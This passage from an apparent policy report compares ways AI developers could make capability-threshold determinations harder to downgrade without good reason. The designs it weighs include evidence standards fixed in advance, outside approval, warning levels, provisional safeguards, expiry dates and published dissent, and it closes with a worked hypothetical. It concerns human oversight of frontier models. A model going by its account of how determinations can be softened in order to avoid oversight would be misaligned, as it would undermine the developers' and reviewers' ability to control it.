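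McCaslin and colleagues try to make such choices visible by asking developers to report the model version, the active safeguards, the number of runs and the results under other testing conditions. A report should also explain which results would rule a capability in or out, what evidence would prove its conclusion wrong, and whether the developer registered this in advance. The standard covers only how developers report their tests, so a company could comply fully and still run a poor test, although it would be harder to run several versions and report only one.

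### What published policies contain

No published safety framework is known to contain an explicit upward-only rule for capability determinations. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which applied from May 2025 until February 2026, came closest, with an upward-only rule about how much to test. A model needed comprehensive testing if it was "notably more capable" than the last one tested, which meant a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms) or six months of accumulated improvements after training. The Responsible Scaling Officer could order comprehensive testing of a model that met neither condition, but the policy did not provide a power to waive testing for a model that met one. After testing, the experts could still reach either finding about the model's capability.

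The table shows how far developers have put each of the main designs into practice.

| Design | Closest existing practice | What is only a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Flat ban on downgrades | None known | The whole design |
| Higher standard of evidence for "not crossed" | Anthropic's 2025 policy | A numerical standard, fixed in advance |
| Outside approval or determination | Outside reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports | Giving the outsiders a binding decision |
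| Intermediate warning levels | Anthropic's 2025 checkpoint and OpenAI's canary thresholds | A full ladder of levels for AI research |
| Safeguards first, assessment later | Anthropic's 2025 policy | A fixed deadline for the later assessment |
| Expiry dates | Regular retesting and Risk Reports | Findings that lapse automatically |
| Published reasons and dissent | Risk Reports and outside reviews | A duty to publish internal dissent |

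The one advantage of a flat ban on downgrades is that outsiders can easily check compliance. If the published test verdict is "above" and the determination is "not crossed", the developer has broken the rule. But the ban gives the developer a reason to dispute the test verdict instead, for example by calling a high score inconclusive. It also excludes conclusive evidence for a downgrade along with weak evidence, whereas the other designs try to exclude only the weak evidence.

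### A higher standard of evidence, fixed in advance

The 2025 policy already required more evidence to conclude that a model had not crossed a threshold than to conclude that it had. To conclude that it had not, Anthropic had to show that it had identified the likely ways the model could cause harm, that its tests gave strong evidence the model lacked the necessary skills, and that researchers with realistic resources could not elicit those skills. It also had to forecast informally how much the results would improve with further training and better elicitation before the next round of testing. If Anthropic could not make this case, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

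This policy was in force when Anthropic cleared Opus 4.6, relying mostly on the staff survey. The requirement for strong evidence did not prevent a finding that the company itself called tenuous, because the same people had to meet the standard and decide whether they had met it.

A numerical standard would leave less room for this. Suppose the prior probability that a model has crossed the capability threshold is 30%, and the developer will clear it only if that probability falls below 5%. The odds then have to fall from 3:7 to 1:19, so the experts need evidence that is at least eight times as likely if the model has not crossed the threshold as if it has. If earlier cases suggested that the experts overstate the strength of their evidence by a factor of three, the developer could ask for evidence that they judge to be 24 times as likely.

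That correction works only for evidence that someone else can check. If the standard applies to the experts' opinion alone, they can offset the correction by exaggerating more. The developer should therefore specify the kind of evidence as well as its strength. It might choose several long research projects before the model is ready, give the model the best tools available, and state how many failures would justify a downgrade. It should also register how it will treat refusals, cheating and technical faults, since each can turn a success into a failure or the reverse.

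Nobody can list all the relevant evidence in advance. Experts may discover something decisive that isn't on the list, like the broken leg in Meehl's example, and the listed projects may become too easy before anyone uses them. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped prespecifying evaluations, partly because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to practically approve them beforehand. A developer could reduce this problem by registering the evidence for one model at a time, a few weeks before testing, and requiring an outsider to agree to the use of any evidence not on the list.

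### Outside approval and independent determination

Outsiders could approve downgrades, so that the developer could raise a determination alone but would need their consent to lower it. Or they could make the whole determination, with the developer supplying evidence. Approving downgrades takes less work, because outsiders step in only when the developer wants a lower determination than the tests or the default would give. But if the tests are saturated and the default is cautious, they would have to step in every time the developer wanted to clear a model.

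In its current policy, Anthropic endorses a version of the second role in principle. It suggests that it would probably be best for third parties to govern all the relevant frontier developers, determine which of them must analyze their risks, and decide whether their safety arguments are adequate. But Anthropic has not given anyone that power over its own determinations, and the opinions its outside reviewers publish do not bind it.

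The trigger for those reviews is also poorly suited to checking downgrades. Only a finding of "crossed" can make a review compulsory, so a finding of "not crossed" removes the requirement for a review that might have challenged it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust or Anthropic can still ask for one, but neither has to. A better trigger would be any finding of "not crossed" that the tests alone do not support.

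The policy already requires a second approval for one kind of self-serving argument. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the risk other companies' models already create, both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. Normally they only hear about the decision afterwards. Anthropic could extend this requirement to downgrades without creating a new institution, although the board has its own interest in the company's success.

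A thorough outside assessment takes time. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's study of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. METR published its review of the August Risk Report's research section 83 days after the report came out, although Anthropic's policy asks for comments within 30 days. If outsiders had to approve a finding before release, even 30 days would be a substantial delay, so a company would have a reason to prefer quick reviewers to careful ones.

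METR has also tried assessing companies independently of their release schedules. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, it assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents inside all four companies during the same month. METR did not decide whether any company had crossed a capability threshold, but evaluators could make those determinations in the same way. With a fixed schedule, a company could not avoid scrutiny by classifying a new model as a minor update. Evaluators could also compare companies and notice if one interpreted similar evidence differently from the others.

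A reviewer's independence depends on the terms of access. Anthropic could have vetoed the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, who expect different terms in future because the company has since announced a new arrangement for independent evaluators. An evaluator whose decision is binding would need access to the underlying data and a right to publish at least the finding. Even then, reviewers may share the staff's assumptions about how fast AI can progress, as METR's failure to foresee the 2026 acceleration suggests.

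### Intermediate warning levels

Adding levels below the main threshold makes each determination less drastic. Anthropic says it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for AI research that would trigger less demanding measures, but it has not yet defined any.

Anthropic's 2025 policy had one early-warning checkpoint. Anthropic considered a model below both of its AI research thresholds if it could not perform a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Reaching the checkpoint did not count as crossing a threshold, but Anthropic promised that it would then publish an update, start testing for the actual thresholds, and aim to have the next security standard in place or nearly so. OpenAI's canary thresholds in cybersecurity are also early warnings, but they served as the final trigger for GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI treated as High because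 it passed all of them.

A developer might set levels at 1.25, 1.5 and 1.75 times the earlier pace of AI research, below the threshold of 2. The lowest level could require publishing the estimate, the next could require an outside review, and the highest could require the security measures that take longest to build. Each would be an alert threshold, a measured value that triggers a response without requiring anyone to claim that the model has the full capability.

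A ladder like this also makes a partial limit on downgrades possible. A developer with only two verdicts has to either allow downgrades or forbid them, but one with five could let its experts lower the verdict by one level on their own authority and require outside approval for larger downgrades. This is closer to the floor in the economic model, because the experts keep some discretion but cannot turn a very high measurement into an all-clear.

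Warning levels require something to measure between "safe" and "crossed". They work well for a rate, since 1.5 comes before 2, but less well for replacing an entire research staff, because a model could gain the missing skills in almost any order. Current models passed the two-to-eight-hour checkpoint long ago, so it could not provide a warning today. When progress is fast, a company can also pass through several levels between Risk Reports. And a company may prefer to stay at a high warning level, since it looks cautious while the strictest measures remain optional.

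### Safeguards first, assessment later

A developer can also act before it has determined whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. The 2025 policy required this when Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below one. The company had to upgrade its safeguards as though the model had crossed the threshold, and conduct a follow-up capability assessment in the meantime. If it could not upgrade at once, it could use temporary measures such as blocking some responses or storing the model on an isolated network. If those were inadequate, it had to replace the model with a less capable one, or delete the model's weights if the risk was theft.

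Keeping the safeguards in place while the experts argue greatly reduces the harm from a slow or biased judgment. It also gives the company a reason to gather good evidence, since it can get the safeguards lifted only by finding some.

But in the written follow-up assessment, Anthropic had to confirm only that the model did not need the next, stronger set of safeguards. The policy did not require it to check whether the model had needed the first upgrade. A footnote acknowledged that there might be "a substantial period" in which Anthropic could not rule out a risk even though the model was not demonstrably close to the threshold. The policy also required the company to re-approve its safeguards at least once a year, but only to confirm that they were suitable and properly implemented. Anthropic said that it might remove the new protections from Claude Opus 4, but its procedure did not schedule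 a review of whether the model needed them.

Without a schedule, a provisional measure can last indefinitely. A fixed date would not have produced clear evidence about Opus 4, but the company would have had to say publicly that it still didn't know.

The approach suits the risk of misuse better than the risk of accelerated AI research. A filter can block a model's dangerous biology answers while experts investigate, but the only way to stop a model from accelerating its developer's own research is to keep the researchers from using it. Provisional measures for AI research would have to be things like stronger security, closer monitoring of the AI agents and an outside review, which reduce some of the dangers of acceleration without slowing it.

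### Expiry dates and published dissent

A finding can become wrong over time. Anthropic's 2025 policy required new testing after six months of improvements in how people use and fine-tune a model, even if the model itself was old. The interval was three months until October 2024, when Anthropic lengthened it because frequent evaluations were leaving its teams too little time to improve their methods. The current policy requires a Risk Report every three to six months, with earlier updates for some models. Neither the 2025 policy nor the current one makes a finding lapse if Anthropic fails to renew it.

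An expiry date would add that consequence, but it should probably work differently for the two findings. A finding of "not crossed" could change to "crossed" unless the developer renewed it with fresh evidence. A finding of "crossed" should not lapse just because somebody missed a deadline, but the expiry date could require the developer to reexamine it and consider a downgrade. This would give the developer a regular chance to correct false alarms.

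Even three months may be a long time for a clearance to last. If the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every four months, a company whose best model handles half the necessary length will reach the threshold in four months. A six-month clearance would be out of date for its last two months. The developer also learns little from retesting if the test is saturated, because the model will pass again and the experts will probably repeat their earlier opinion. The developer needs new evidence each time, such as a harder project or the outcome of something the experts predicted.

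Publishing reasons and disagreements makes a poor downgrade embarrassing, though it does not restrict downgrades directly. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to describe any notable disagreement over how to interpret the results, and to state how much time they had to interpret them before deployment. Anthropic's policy asks outside reviewers to publish their disagreements with a Risk Report. Staff feedback goes to the two decision-makers and then to the board and the Trust, but the policy doesn't require the company to publish it. Anthropic must share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees. Until July 2026, it had to share the report with all staff who had ordinary clearance.

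A useful disclosure would give the full spread of the experts' probabilities. "The median was 10%, and three of 16 people said more than 50%" is much more informative than "our experts concluded that the model had not crossed". The record would also let the company check later whether the dissenters were better judges than the majority. Such a disclosure would need finer answer options, which METR (2026) recommended in its review of the February Risk Report.

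Publishing the answers can also distort them. In a small team, colleagues may guess who dissented, and employees who expect their answers to appear in the news may give safer ones. An outside body could collect the answers and publish only the totals. The developer would still write the question, so it should also publish the exact wording.

### One model under three designs

A hypothetical developer uses Anthropic's current threshold for AI research. Its new model passes every test that was meant to rule the capability out, so the test verdict is inconclusive. Of 20 researchers surveyed, seven think AI has already doubled the company's pace of progress and 13 think it has not. Their median probability for a doubling is 30%. The company's capability index has been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. These are the same figures that METR estimated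 for Anthropic.

Under a flat ban with a cautious default, the determination is "crossed", and the 13 researchers who disagree make no difference.

Under a fixed standard of evidence, the developer has announced that it will find "not crossed" only if the probability is below 5%. The median of 30% is far above that limit, and the confidence interval includes values well above 2. The developer therefore finds "crossed" again, but it also publishes that it would reverse this determination if there were good evidence that AI did not cause most of the increase.

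Under a system of warning levels, a measured factor of 1.5 triggers a warning. The verdict becomes "crossed" if the factor reaches 2 or a majority of the researchers vote to raise the verdict. Neither has happened, so the verdict is "warning", which brings an outside review and stronger security but no delay.

Suppose three months later, the researchers trace most of the increase to a training method that people devised without much help from AI. Outside reviewers check the records and agree, so the probability falls to 2%. The index is unchanged because the explanation concerns only the cause of the increase.

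| Design | Verdict at first | Verdict three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Flat ban, cautious default | Crossed | Crossed |
| Fixed standard of evidence | Crossed | Not crossed |
| Warning levels | Warning | Warning |

The fixed standard works best in this case because it requires caution while the cause is unknown and allows a downgrade once there is good evidence. The ban keeps the strictest measures in place for no benefit. The warning also remains after it is no longer justified, because it depends only on the index, but it is much less burdensome.

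If the investigation had instead found that AI was responsible and the true factor was above 2, the first two designs would have been right from the start. The warning system would have applied any measure reserved for "crossed" three months late. How much the delay mattered would depend on what the warning had already triggered. If a miss is as bad as 19 false alarms, a 30% probability justifies more than a review.

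The warning system is also the most sensitive to how the developer measures progress. Bot Mutiny reports that the factor fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers in its analysis of Anthropic. METR said this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. With a factor of 1.4, the imaginary developer would not even have issued a warning. It would have to choose its method before seeing the results, because otherwise it could lower the verdict by switching from one reasonable analysis to another.
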